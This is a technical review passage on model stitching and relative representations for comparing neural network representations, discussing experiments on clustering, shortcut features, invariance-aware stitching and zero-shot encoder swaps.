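To control which features a network uses, Smith and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on altered versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave the images coloured backgrounds and made four data sets:

- In *Correlated*, each digit always has the same background colour, so either the shape or the colour gives the answer.
- In *Digit*, the background colours are random and the label is the digit.
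- In *Colour*, the digits are random and the label is the background colour.
- In *Colour-Only*, there is no digit, and the label is the colour.

They stitched senders trained on each data set into a receiver trained on *Digit*, and used the *Correlated* images to train and test the stitching layer. The intact receiver got 97.8% of these images right. Every stitched network did better at all five positions they tried, including those whose sender had learned to classify by colour.

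A network trained on colours may still pass on the shape of the digit, especially from its early layers, which could explain this result. To rule this out, the researchers took a receiver trained on ordinary grey digits, on which it had 99.0% accuracy, and trained and tested the stitching layer only on plain coloured images. The hybrid now had to answer "0" for one colour, "1" for another, and so on. It was right 100% of the time at every position, although neither the images nor the sender's activations contained any information about digits.

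Next they left out the sender. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to make 6,000 artificial activation vectors around each. These also stitched successfully into the *Digit* receiver.

The results are consistent with the proof in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that the stitching penalty measures information about the labels. The proof doesn't cover which input features gave the network this information. If colour determines the label, a network that records only colour has all the information a perfect stitch requires.

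Smith and colleagues repeated the experiments with ResNet-50s on harder data. The table shows the percentage of inputs each hybrid classified correctly with the stitch before the given block or the final classifier.

| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
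| ImageNet, ten classes → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

In the first row, the hybrid sorts a thousand clusters of random vectors into a thousand classes of photographs. In the second, the receiver was trained to identify ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The network's last layer could sort ten classes of ImageNet photographs with 88.4% accuracy, although the network had never seen a photograph in training. The networks in the last two rows use different visual features. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. Stylized ImageNet is a version of the data in which texture no longer predicts the class, so networks trained on it have to use shape.

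The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the third row, where it is the receiver's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which is higher than on the stylized ones. The researchers chose these baselines because they are hard to beat. The birdsong network, for instance, gets only 6.6% of the photographs right without a stitching layer. But in the first two rows the hybrid and the baseline solve different tasks. A score of 100% on random clusters doesn't mean that the clusters suit the ImageNet network better than photographs do, because the clusters are much easier to tell apart.

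These experiments also differ from the usual procedure, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Bansal and colleagues stitched networks using the images and labels the networks were trained on, whereas in these experiments the stitching layer often learned a task new to the receiver. They show that a stitch can succeed without shared information, but not how often this happens between two networks trained on the same photographs.

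The same paper disputes the use of stitching to rank networks. Bansal and colleagues argued that if a sender improves a receiver, the sender's features are better. On the *Correlated* images, the network trained on *Colour-Only* had 68.6% accuracy and the *Digit* network 97.8%. Stitching raised the *Digit* network's accuracy to 99.9% when the *Colour-Only* network was the sender, and the *Colour-Only* network's accuracy to 98.5% when the roles were reversed. By Bansal and colleagues' reasoning, each network would have better features than the other. Even stitching the *Digit* network into itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so part of the gain came from the stitching layer. That layer was trained on images in which colour predicts the digit, a clue the *Digit* network could not have learned. Bansal and colleagues' experiments introduced no such new clue, so the contradiction weakens their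 argument for ranking networks but does not refute it.

### Why clustering is enough

Smith and colleagues attribute their results to clustering. If the sender's activations for each class form a compact group, the stitching layer only has to move each group to a place where the receiver classifies it correctly. Simple algebra shows why an affine map can do this.

Let *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ be the sender's average activation vectors for the *k* classes. Suppose they are affinely independent, meaning that none lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the others. For example, three points are affinely independent if they are not on one line. The differences *m*₂ − *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ − *m*₁ are then linearly independent.

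Now choose any *k* points *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ in the receiver's activation space. A linear map can send linearly independent vectors to any vectors at all, so there is a matrix M with

M(*m*ᵢ − *m*₁) = *t*ᵢ − *t*₁ for every *i*.

Set *b* = *t*₁ − M*m*₁. The affine map *s*(*z*) = M*z* + *b* then gives

*s*(*m*ᵢ) = M(*m*ᵢ − *m*₁) + M*m*₁ + *b* = (*t*ᵢ − *t*₁) + *t*₁ = *t*ᵢ.

If each *t*ᵢ is the activation vector of an image that the receiver correctly places in class *i*, the hybrid classifies every class average correctly.

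For example, suppose a sender with two units represents red as (0, 0), green as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1). The receiver recognises digits, and its activations are (5, 5) for a 0, (2, 8) for a 1 and (9, 0) for a 2. The map

(*x*, *y*) → (5 − 3*x* + 4*y*, 5 + 3*x* − 5*y*)

sends red to the 0, green to the 1 and blue to the 2. Another affine map would send red to the 1, green to the 2 and blue to the 0, and any of the six possible pairings would work equally well.

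Real activations are spread around their class average. The stitch maps a vector *m*ᵢ + *e* to *t*ᵢ + M*e*, and the hybrid still gives the right answer if M*e* is too small to carry the point into another class's region. The clusters must be narrow compared with the distances between them. A layer with *d* units can contain at most *d* + 1 affinely independent points, so ten classes need at least 9 units and a thousand classes need at least 999. The random centres that Smith and colleagues drew are almost certain to be independent in a layer with enough units.

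The algebra applies directly where the activations for an input form a single vector, as they do just before a ResNet's final classifier. Earlier in a convolutional network, a 1×1 convolution uses the same map at every grid position, so it can't map each class to arbitrary activations. The random clusters stitched poorly before the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, which is consistent with this restriction. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might also have helped there.

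Their most direct evidence that the pairing of classes is arbitrary comes from shifted labels. They cut a network trained on grey digits, joined it back to itself, and trained the stitching layer with every label moved up by one, so that the hybrid had to call a 7 an 8. At the later layers, the hybrid did this as accurately as the original network named the true digits, but at the earlier layers it was less accurate. The sender and receiver have identical representations here, yet the stitch succeeds by matching activations that the original network classifies as different digits.

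They also widened the random clusters to see whether stitching would fail. For the network trained on grey digits, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% when the noise radius doubled from 0.5 to 1. The clustering explanation predicts a drop, but this one is small, so the experiment is a weak test of that explanation.

Clustering would also explain the pattern Hernandez and colleagues found. A classifier's later layers group images by class more tightly than its early layers do, so a late sender layer can give well-separated groups to receiver layers at many depths. An early sender layer doesn't provide such groups, and if it feeds a late receiver layer, few layers remain to form them.

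### Robust and non-robust networks

Earlier evidence for the clustering explanation comes from networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. Adversarial training makes a network more robust by including such images in its training data. Robust accuracy is accuracy on these images, and plain accuracy is accuracy on unaltered ones.

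Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched robust and non-robust ResNet-18s in every combination. Stitching worked at every depth when they trained the stitching layer for plain accuracy, so by that standard robust and non-robust networks have compatible representations. But when a non-robust sender supplied more than the first few layers, the hybrid's robust accuracy vanished.

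They then trained the stitching layer on adversarial examples. Two robust networks could be stitched with both kinds of accuracy intact. When only one network was robust, the result depended on where the networks were cut. With a cut in the middle, some hybrids whose stitching layers were trained only on adversarial examples put most images in a single class. But when a robust sender supplied most of the layers, its last few layers could be replaced with those of a non-robust network with little loss of robustness.

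Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the last layers are interchangeable because the activations have already formed clusters by then, whether or not the network is robust. To test this, they stitched networks trained on CIFAR-10 to networks trained on photographs of house numbers, which also have ten classes. Either network's last layers could replace the other's without hurting accuracy on the task of the network that supplied the early layers. The networks had learned from quite different pictures, so what their last layers had in common was the task of sorting inputs into ten groups.

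Two networks can therefore be similar for one purpose but not another, and anyone reporting a stitching result should always state which quantity the stitching layer was trained to preserve.

### Training the joint on inputs the sender cannot distinguish

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a version of stitching without this blind spot. Ordinary stitching checks whether the sender's activations can produce the right output. Their version also checks whether inputs that share a representation in the sender also share one in the receiver.

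The method needs pairs of images that the sender represents almost identically. For each training image *x*, the researchers start with random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 steps to bring the sender's activations at the cut as close as possible to those for *x*. They call the result, *x*′, an identically represented input. It may look nothing like *x* to a person, because it only has to reproduce what the sender responds to.

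They then train the stitching layer on the generated images and test the hybrid on ordinary ones. With F₁ for the sender's early part, G for the whole receiver and G₂ for its later part, the two versions look for a stitching layer *s* such that

- ordinary stitching: G₂(*s*(F₁(*x*))) ≈ G(*x*)
- invariance-aware stitching: G₂(*s*(F₁(*x*′))) ≈ G(*x*′)

Since F₁(*x*′) is almost equal to F₁(*x*), the stitching layer receives nearly the same activations for both images, but its target is now the receiver's response to the generated image instead of the real one. If the receiver also responds to *x* and *x*′ in nearly the same way, the target barely changes and the stitch works as before. Otherwise, the stitching layer learns to reproduce responses that are wrong for the real images, and the hybrid does badly on the test.

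For example, a sender might rely on a single coloured pixel that gives away the class. A generated image for a photograph of a cat only needs to contain whatever makes the sender react as if the cat pixel were there, and the rest can remain noise. A receiver that recognises cats by their appearance responds to this image as it would to noise, so the stitching layer has no useful target.

The method works only if the targets come from the receiver. Training with the true labels would not reveal the difference, because *x*′ has the same label as *x* and the sender produces the same activations for both. The researchers used three kinds of target: the receiver's final outputs, its activations at the cut (direct matching), and a new one, functional latent alignment. Functional latent alignment adds up the errors in the receiver's activations from the cut to the last layer before the classifier.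 It divides each error by the size of the target so that layers with large activations don't dominate. It is stricter than comparing only final outputs and, unlike direct matching, accounts for how the receiver processes the activations.

A hybrid's score on each test image was *g*·*h* divided by the larger of *g*·*g* and *h*·*h*, where *h* and *g* are the class probabilities from the hybrid and the intact receiver. The score is 1 only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so it is more demanding than accuracy.

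The main experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the receiver, with four senders that should be progressively less similar to it: the receiver itself, a copy trained from another random seed, a network trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR, and a network trained on images with a coloured pixel that reveals the class. The last network does little better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so it must have relied on the pixel.

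With ordinary stitching, all four senders agreed closely with the receiver at the deeper layers, whichever target the researchers used, including direct matching. Avoiding out-of-distribution activations was therefore not enough to expose the difference. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement for the shortcut-trained sender quickly fell to chance, and the four senders ranked in the expected order. When the researchers trained the stitching layer on the generated images with true labels, the results were similar to those from ordinary stitching. The generated images therefore still contained the class information the sender uses, so the drop to chance was not simply due to uninformative images.

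A second experiment tested whether the stitching layer itself could learn a shortcut. The images used to train the stitching layer contained added pixels that revealed the class, and neither network had seen such pixels in its own training. Ordinary stitching used these pixels, while invariance-aware stitching used them much less, often hardly at all.

They also tested robust and non-robust networks again, and found disagreements on unaltered images that ordinary stitching had missed. Pairs of robust networks agreed the most. Jones and colleagues had already argued that robust networks converge on a shared representation, but *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) objects that a key part of their evidence came from CKA and that their experiments focused on representations rather than predictions. Invariance-aware stitching gives the claim some support that doesn't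 depend on CKA.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent, correct measure of functional similarity, so they could only check whether their results matched reasonable expectations. They tested only image classifiers, and none of the three targets was best for every architecture. In transformers, matching the receiver's final outputs usually gave the highest agreement but also gave the stitching layer more opportunity to exploit new shortcuts. The generated images were also less reliable on a larger data set with 100 ImageNet classes, where the sender's activations for *x* and *x*′ led to noticeably different outputs in some networks.

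A low score is also harder to interpret than a high one. The generated images are often far from anything in the training data, and two networks that treat all ordinary photographs alike could still react differently to them. The test is therefore stricter than checking agreement on natural images. That is appropriate if the question is whether two networks rely on the same features, but it may be too strict if the question is only whether they would classify photographs the same way.

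### What a failed stitch shows

A stitch can fail because no map in the stitching family connects the two layers, or because training didn't find one that exists. In the experiments with Stylized ImageNet, the sender's low accuracy also contributed. It classified only 56.2% of the stylized images correctly by itself, so a hybrid built on its activations was unlikely to reach the receiver's 76.1% on ordinary photographs. The best hybrid reached 49.2%. This failure is weak evidence about whether shape and texture features are compatible.

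Smith and colleagues trained each of these stitching layers for only 20 passes through the data, without tuning the settings. In a separate test with a VGG19, another convolutional network, they stitched in random clusters from several starting points. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, so a single run could have been misleading.

Even so, task loss matching is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds, and Balogh and Jelasity still recommend using a failure as evidence that two layers are not functionally similar. Task loss matching allows any activations that lead the receiver to the right answer, including unnatural ones, so if it fails after careful training, there is probably no suitable map. A failure of direct matching rules out less, because it may only reflect differences that don't affect the receiver's output.

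Stitching the receiver to itself with the same settings tests the training procedure, because the identity map is a perfect solution. Athanasiadis and colleagues did this with a large vision transformer on the 100 ImageNet classes. When they trained the stitching layer to match the receiver's final outputs, it did not recover the identity map, so the poor score in that case came from the training and not from the representations.

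## How relative representations work and when they fail

A stitching layer trained on the task can move the sender's activations anywhere the receiver gives the right answer, and this freedom caused many misleading stitches. Relative representations remove the trained layer. Like CKA, they use similarities between inputs, which can match across two networks even when the networks' units don't correspond. CKA reduces a whole table of these similarities to one score, while a relative representation keeps a few columns of such a table, one for each chosen reference input, and uses them as input to a network's later layers.

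### Similarities in place of coordinates

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*. They call the early part of a network the encoder and the later part the decoder, and they join one network's encoder to another's decoder in four steps.

1. Choose K inputs as anchors, fix their order, and run them through every encoder.
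2. For each input, compute the cosine between its activation vector z and each anchor's vector. The K cosines are the input's relative representation, r = (cos(z, a₁), …, cos(z, a_K)), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).
3. Train one network's decoder on the relative representations from its own encoder.
4. Replace that encoder with another network's. Compute the cosines from the new encoder's vectors for the same anchors, and pass them to the decoder with no further training.

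The last step, zero-shot stitching, can join networks with different numbers of units, because the list of cosines always has K entries.

The table uses an example with two units and two anchors to show which changes leave the cosines the same. Each row is one change to the whole activation space, so the anchors change along with z.

| Change | z | First anchor | Second anchor | Relative representation |
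|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| quarter turn, then everything doubled | (−8, 6) | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| first unit × 2 | (6, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| 1 added to first unit | (4, 4) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.71, 1.00) |

The rotation and the doubling change every coordinate but neither cosine. Stretching one unit or shifting the vectors does change the cosines. An affine stitching layer would absorb both of these changes, so relative representations are stricter than trained stitching here. They are looser than CKA in one respect, because cosines ignore each vector's length. If the anchors stay fixed, (6, 8) has the same relative representation as (3, 4), whereas CKA ignores only a scale factor that all inputs share.

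Whether the method works therefore depends on how two trained networks differ. Moschella and colleagues assume that changing the starting weights, data order or training settings transforms the activations only in ways that preserve angles. Their motivating example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then rebuilds the image from it. They trained one several times on handwritten digits, using vectors of only two numbers. The digits formed nearly the same arrangement each time, but in a different position.

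### The first experiments

The simplest test needed no decoder. A word embedding assigns a vector to each word, and Moschella and colleagues took two embeddings of English, FastText and Word2Vec, which had learned from different text. From about 20,000 shared words they drew 300 at random as anchors. For each word, they looked up its relative representation from one embedding among those from the other. The nearest entry was usually the word itself: the reciprocal of its rank averaged 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. They also compared each word's ten nearest neighbours in the two spaces. The number of shared neighbours divided by the number in either list averaged 0.34 and 0.39, which means that five or six of the ten were typically the same. (The original paper presents these figures as the share of exact matches. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*,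 corrects this to an average overlap.)

With raw activations, all these scores were about 0, which is a weak baseline for separately trained models.

Image encoders agreed less closely. On CIFAR-10, Moschella and colleagues compared two vision transformers with 384 and 768 units, using 500 anchors. The cosine between an image's relative representations in the two models averaged 0.97, but only about two of its ten nearest neighbours matched, and the average reciprocal rank was 0.27 to 0.30. The 0.97 is a poor guide to how closely the encoders agree, because even different images can have a high cosine if all images have similar relative representations.

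In the second experiment, Moschella and colleagues trained autoencoders on four image collections, using five seeds for each. They then paired the encoder from one seed with the decoder from another. They did the same with variational autoencoders, whose training also pushes the compressed vectors towards a standard distribution. The table gives the mean squared error of the rebuilt images, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over the four collections.

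| Model and input to the decoder | Own encoder | Encoder from another seed |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, raw activations | 1.6 | 100.6 |
| Autoencoder, relative representations | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Variational autoencoder, raw activations | 2.8 | 91.3 |
| Variational autoencoder, relative representations | 5.2 | 15.0 |

Maiorca calculates that relative representations lowered the error of the swapped models by a factor of 5 to 35, depending on the model and the images. A swapped autoencoder still had about three times the error of an unswapped one that also used relative representations, and five times that of an ordinary autoencoder. Results on CIFAR-100 also varied a lot between seeds.

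In the third experiment, they trained a classifier to predict whether an English product review came with a good or bad rating, using an English language model's activations. They then replaced the English model with a Spanish, French or Japanese one and tested the classifier on reviews in that language. Each anchor was the same text in English and the other language, either a machine-translated review or one of 768 Wikipedia sentences. The table gives F1 scores, which combine false positives and false negatives into a number up to 100. Guessing would score about 50.

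| Encoder and reviews | Raw activations | Relative, translated reviews as anchors | Relative, Wikipedia anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

The classifier had never received input from the other three models, and it still worked well for Spanish and French. Japanese was much harder.

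Swapping classifiers between encoders of different design gave mixed results. Among four English-language transformer models, a classifier that sorts questions into six types scored 88.1 with its own encoder. After a swap, it scored 75.9 with relative representations and 21.5 with raw activations. On five-star ratings, the score with relative representations fell from 48.9 to 33.2 after a swap.

The image encoders differed more. They were three vision transformers and RexNet, a convolutional network, all pretrained and frozen. The classifiers sorted CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups or ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

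| Encoder | Decoder trained on | CIFAR-100, 20 groups | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger transformer | larger transformer | 91.9 | 78.9 |
| smaller transformer | larger transformer | 84.3 | 48.3 |
| RexNet | larger transformer | 76.8 | 30.8 |
| RexNet | RexNet | 80.2 | 72.6 |
| larger transformer | RexNet | 55.0 | 37.4 |

With raw activations, swaps between encoders of equal width scored below 0.1 on ImageNet, so relative representations recover a great deal of performance. But with 1,000 classes, swapping the encoder still lowers the score by 30 to 48 points in these pairs, far more than most of the drops Bansal and colleagues reported for trained stitches between networks of the same architecture.

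### What has to hold

The method needs anchors that both networks can process and that have the same meaning for both. Two image classifiers can use the same photographs, but an image model and a language model need pairs such as a photograph and its caption. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that such pairs are often scarce, especially outside images and text. The pairs don't have to be perfect, since machine translations worked. They also don't have to come from the task's own data, since Wikipedia sentences worked, although the score for French fell by eight points. Maiorca describes a method that starts with a few known pairs and estimates the rest. With a tenth as many known pairs, it did about as well as a full set, while using only those few pairs did far worse on CIFAR-10.

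The most doubtful assumption is that networks differ only by angle-preserving changes. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, point out that this excludes rescaling units separately, which ReLU and other common nonlinear functions allow. So two networks with identical behaviour may well differ by a stretched row, as in the example.

Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *From Bricks to Bridges*, tested the assumption with four kinds of autoencoder on four image collections, each trained from five seeds. They built relative representations with cosines and with several kinds of distance, then measured how well the seeds agreed under each. The best choice varied with the type of autoencoder and with the images. If seeds differed only by rotation and scale, cosines should have done at least as well as the distances in every case. For pretrained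 image and text models, the best choice also depended on the architecture.

Shifts in the activations also cause problems. Moschella and colleagues rely on normalization inside the networks to keep activations centered on zero, but transformer activations often aren't. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as crowded into a cone that points away from zero. All the cosines are then nearly equal, so small errors matter. Cosines are also unstable for vectors close to zero. Adding 0.1 to the second unit of (0.1, 0) turns the vector by 45 degrees, while the same addition to (3, 4) turns it by less than 1 degree.

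Relative representations also need enough anchors, and the anchors must be varied. With only the first anchor of the example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both become 0.6, so no decoder can distinguish them. Repeating an anchor adds no information. Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors when the encoders were frozen. When they trained the encoder and decoder together, more anchors didn't always help, and some models collapsed.

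The method of picking anchors mattered little in most cases. Random choice did nearly as well as methods that spread the anchors over the space. Anchors drawn from the thousand most common words after the first 400 did somewhat worse, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.84 against 0.94 in one direction.

Moschella and colleagues attribute the poor CIFAR-100 results of decoders trained on RexNet to having too few anchors, as RexNet was the only encoder with more units than there were anchors. This explanation is uncertain because Svendsen and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they repeated the test with 300 random anchors. Decoders trained on RexNet scored 71 to 78 with transformer encoders, while the RexNet encoder scored only 53 to 57 with decoders trained on transformers.

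The last requirement is a decoder trained on relative representations. An ordinary pretrained decoder can't use them, so only the swap is "zero-shot". Relative representations also reduce performance even without a swap, because cosines discard the length of each vector. For image classifiers trained from scratch, the loss was under 0.2 points on three easy data sets and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100.

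The loss of accuracy from relative representations is clearer in a multilingual language model. Such a model already represents several languages in one space, so a classifier trained on its English activations also works directly on its Japanese ones. Moschella and colleagues tested this by predicting five-star ratings from reviews. The classifier scored 58.0 on Japanese reviews with raw activations and 48.5 with relative representations. On English reviews, the language it was trained on, it scored 65.3 and 58.2, respectively.

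### Repairs and their costs

García-Castellanos and colleagues normalize each unit's activations before taking cosines, subtracting the unit's mean over a batch of inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. Doubling a unit's activations also doubles its standard deviation, so the scaling cancels, and subtracting the mean removes any shift. However, the method is no longer exactly invariant to rotation, because rotating the axes changes each unit's standard deviation.

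They argue that the loss is small in wide layers because rotating a random vector gives nearly the same result as some reordering of its entries, and reordering still doesn't affect the method. But the reordering depends on the vector, and the argument doesn't establish that the input and the anchor undergo the same one, which is necessary for their cosine to stay the same. Their experiment gives better support, since normalization improved zero-shot stitching between language models they had fine-tuned on a text task in several languages.

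In *From Bricks to Bridges*, Cannistraci and colleagues compute four relative representations instead of choosing a single similarity measure. The four use cosine similarity, Euclidean distance, Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates) and Chebyshev distance (the largest absolute difference). A small trained module then combines them for the decoder. In their zero-shot tests on images, text and graphs, the combination scored best and didn't require knowing how the networks differed.

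However, a change that leaves some of the measures the same can still alter the combination. A shift, for example, changes the cosines but not the three distances, so part of the decoder's input still differs from what it was trained on. Stretching a single unit changes all four measures. Maiorca reports that between different architectures, the combination can do worse than one well-chosen measure.

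*Direct translation* maps one activation space to the other without converting both to a shared format. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) fits this map using the anchors as pairs of points. In the example, the map has to send (2, 0) to (1, 0) and leave (0, 1) unchanged. Halving the first coordinate does this, and it also returns the stretched vector (6, 4) to (3, 4), which an ordinary decoder can then use. This is the direct matching of Csiszárik and colleagues, fitted to a limited set of paired inputs.

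Moschella's thesis compares the approaches on six image encoders and seven text encoders, with a linear classifier as the decoder. The table gives average scores after a swap, with 1 as the maximum. All vectors had unit length.

| Data set | No swap | Relative representations | Fitted rotation | Fitted affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
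| Question types | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Relative representations did much worse on question types here than in the first experiments, which used different encoders and classifiers. A fitted rotation did almost as well as an affine map, so Moschella concludes that these encoders differ mostly by a rotation. But relative representations ignore rotations, so they should also have worked well if a rotation were the only difference. They may have done poorly because the activations crowd into a cone, so the decoder has to separate nearly equal cosines.

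Fitted rotations worked less well for autoencoders. An affine map reproduced the other model's activations better than a rotation did on all four image datasets, and Moschella takes this as a sign that autoencoders differ by more than rotations.

Direct translation requires a separate map for every ordered pair of networks, so ten networks need 90 maps but only ten relative representations. For networks with d units, an unrestricted linear map also needs at least d independent anchors to be determined. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) combines the two approaches. It centers the activations, computes their relative representations, and converts these into the target network's coordinates. According to Maiorca, classifiers used this way scored 3 to 20 points lower than they did with their own encoders.

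A more radical change replaces cosines with geodesic distances, which are measured along the curved surface where the activations lie. Bending a sheet of paper changes the straight-line distances between points on it but not the distances along the sheet. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) tested this on pairs of autoencoders, using 10,000 test images for each pair. The task was to match each activation vector in the first model to the vector in the second model that came from the same image. With only a few anchors, geodesic distances recovered the matches almost perfectly, better than cosines, a fitted linear map or a fitted rotation.

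Comparing geodesic distances requires estimating the surface and tests for a looser kind of sameness. Two spaces that differ by a bend can match in all their geodesic distances even though no rotation or affine map turns one into the other. A match therefore shows that the surfaces have the same intrinsic geometry, but not that a single linear layer could work on both.

Svendsen and colleagues change both the anchors and the similarity. Each of their anchors is a weighted average of the activations for many inputs, with the same weights in every network. Averaging cancels some of the differences that affect single inputs, and training the weights spreads the anchors out. In place of the cosine they use the whitened inner product,

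s(z, a) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the mean activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the units. If an affine change turns every z into Mz + b, then Σ becomes MΣMᵀ, and M and b both cancel. All four rows of the first table would therefore give the same list. Unlike the cosine, this similarity also keeps information about how far a vector lies from the mean.

They tested it on the 20 groups of CIFAR-100 and on reviews in five languages, with 300 anchors. They used the encoder under test only to compute its activations, not to train the anchor weights.

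| Encoder under test | Decoder trained on | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened | Encoder's own decoder, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet | larger transformer | 53.1 | 78.3 | 81.6 |
| larger transformer | RexNet | 77.7 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| French model | English model | 68.6 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| English model | Chinese model | 71.7 | 88.3 | 90.3 |

Nearly all of the loss disappears, even between a convolutional network and a transformer. The comparison changes both the anchors and the similarity measure, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

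A measure that ignores every affine change is also open to Kornblith and colleagues' objection to CCA, which applies when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. The covariance matrix then can't be inverted, so researchers must use a pseudoinverse or shrink the matrix towards a simpler one, and shrinking gives up exact invariance. CIFAR-100 has far more images than these encoders have units, so the objection matters little for the figures in the table. It matters more for another of the tests, which used 3,300 generated sentences and language models with up to 2,048 units.

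*ReLATE* (2026), which connects image and text models, learns its anchors as free vectors in each network's space by training on paired images and captions. These anchors do not correspond to any input, and a successful match between the two networks depends on training, much as it does with a stitching layer.

### What a successful swap proves

Perfect agreement between relative representations would be strong evidence that two networks are equivalent. Suppose that both networks give every input, including the anchors, the same cosines with the anchors, and that the anchors' vectors span each network's activation space. The two representations are then equal up to a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and a separate change of length for each input. This is because the anchors make the same angles with one another in both networks, so some rotation carries the directions of one set onto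 those of the other. A vector's cosines with the anchors determine its direction, so the same rotation works for all inputs. If the anchors don't span the space, the result holds only for the part of each vector that lies in their span.

A working swap requires only that the relations to the anchors are preserved well enough for the decoder to give the right output. A classifier can do this even when the two networks' lists of similarities differ considerably, because each input only has to land on the correct side of a boundary. Rebuilding an image is a harder test because the decoder needs many details of the input.

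Class labels alone could be enough to make different classifiers' relative representations match. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, describes the last hidden layer of a network trained until it makes no errors on its training data. The activations of each class shrink towards their class average, and the averages spread out until all the angles between them are equal. Measured from the overall mean, the cosine between any two of *k* class averages is −1/(*k* − 1). With ten classes, once the classes have fully collapsed, every input has a cosine of 1 with anchors from its own class and −0.11 with all the others.

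Any two networks that reached this state would have identical relative representations for the same labelled images, whichever features they used. One could recognise digits by shape and the other by background colour, if each digit always appeared on its own colour. Swapping their encoders would work perfectly on those images. Hernandez and colleagues considered a similar explanation of trained stitching.

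These studies did not test this argument, because none of them swapped the encoders of networks known to use different features. It also applies only in part to pretrained encoders, which never learned the classes used to test them. However, *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) shows in theory and in experiments that the clustering extends to new images and even to classes absent from training. An ImageNet encoder may therefore group CIFAR-100 images by class too.

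Two experiments come close to testing the argument. *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) aligned pairs of image encoders by comparing how activations vary across each space. One version used no anchors, only the class label of each image. This was enough for zero-shot stitching between the encoders, and it beat a rotation fitted to a small number of anchors. At least for classification, knowing each image's class can replace knowing which activations come from the same image.

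García-Castellanos and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls each class's activations into a dense cluster, and zero-shot stitching improved. This also fits the argument, though tighter clusters would help any classifier tolerate slightly wrong inputs.

Classes alone don't explain other results. Swapping encoders still worked fairly well for autoencoders, which don't use labels, and word embeddings have no classes either. In the CIFAR-10 comparison of two vision transformers, the two networks' lists of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared about two images on average. If the networks agreed only on class, each list would be a random sample from the image's class, and with about 20,000 images in ten classes, the lists would share only about 0.05 images on average. Finer groups learned from ImageNet, such as dog breeds, could account for some of this overlap, but the networks clearly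 agreed on more than the ten labels.

The class explanation could more easily account for Moschella and colleagues' evidence that similar relative representations go with good performance. They trained about 2,000 models to sort scientific papers into seven subjects and compared each with one accurate reference model. Similarity to the reference and accuracy rose together during training, with an average correlation of 0.955 after they excluded the models that never reached 50% accuracy. Any model that learns to separate the same seven subjects will come to resemble the reference in this respect.

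Zero-shot stitching rules out one way trained stitching can mislead. The anchors fix which cluster goes with which, so no layer can learn a new pairing of classes, as one did in Smith and colleagues' test with shifted labels. Random clusters would also fail to stitch unless someone paired them with real anchors.

Maiorca responds to Smith and colleagues' criticism by arguing that task performance can mislead mainly when researchers train the stitching layer to maximize it, whereas most of the thesis's experiments either swap parts without training or compare geometry directly. This addresses the problem of a trained stitching layer performing well by exploiting shortcuts, but not the possibility that two networks separate the same classes using different features. Maiorca also expects networks trained on unrelated subjects to share no geometry the method could use, but acknowledges that none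 of the experiments tests this.

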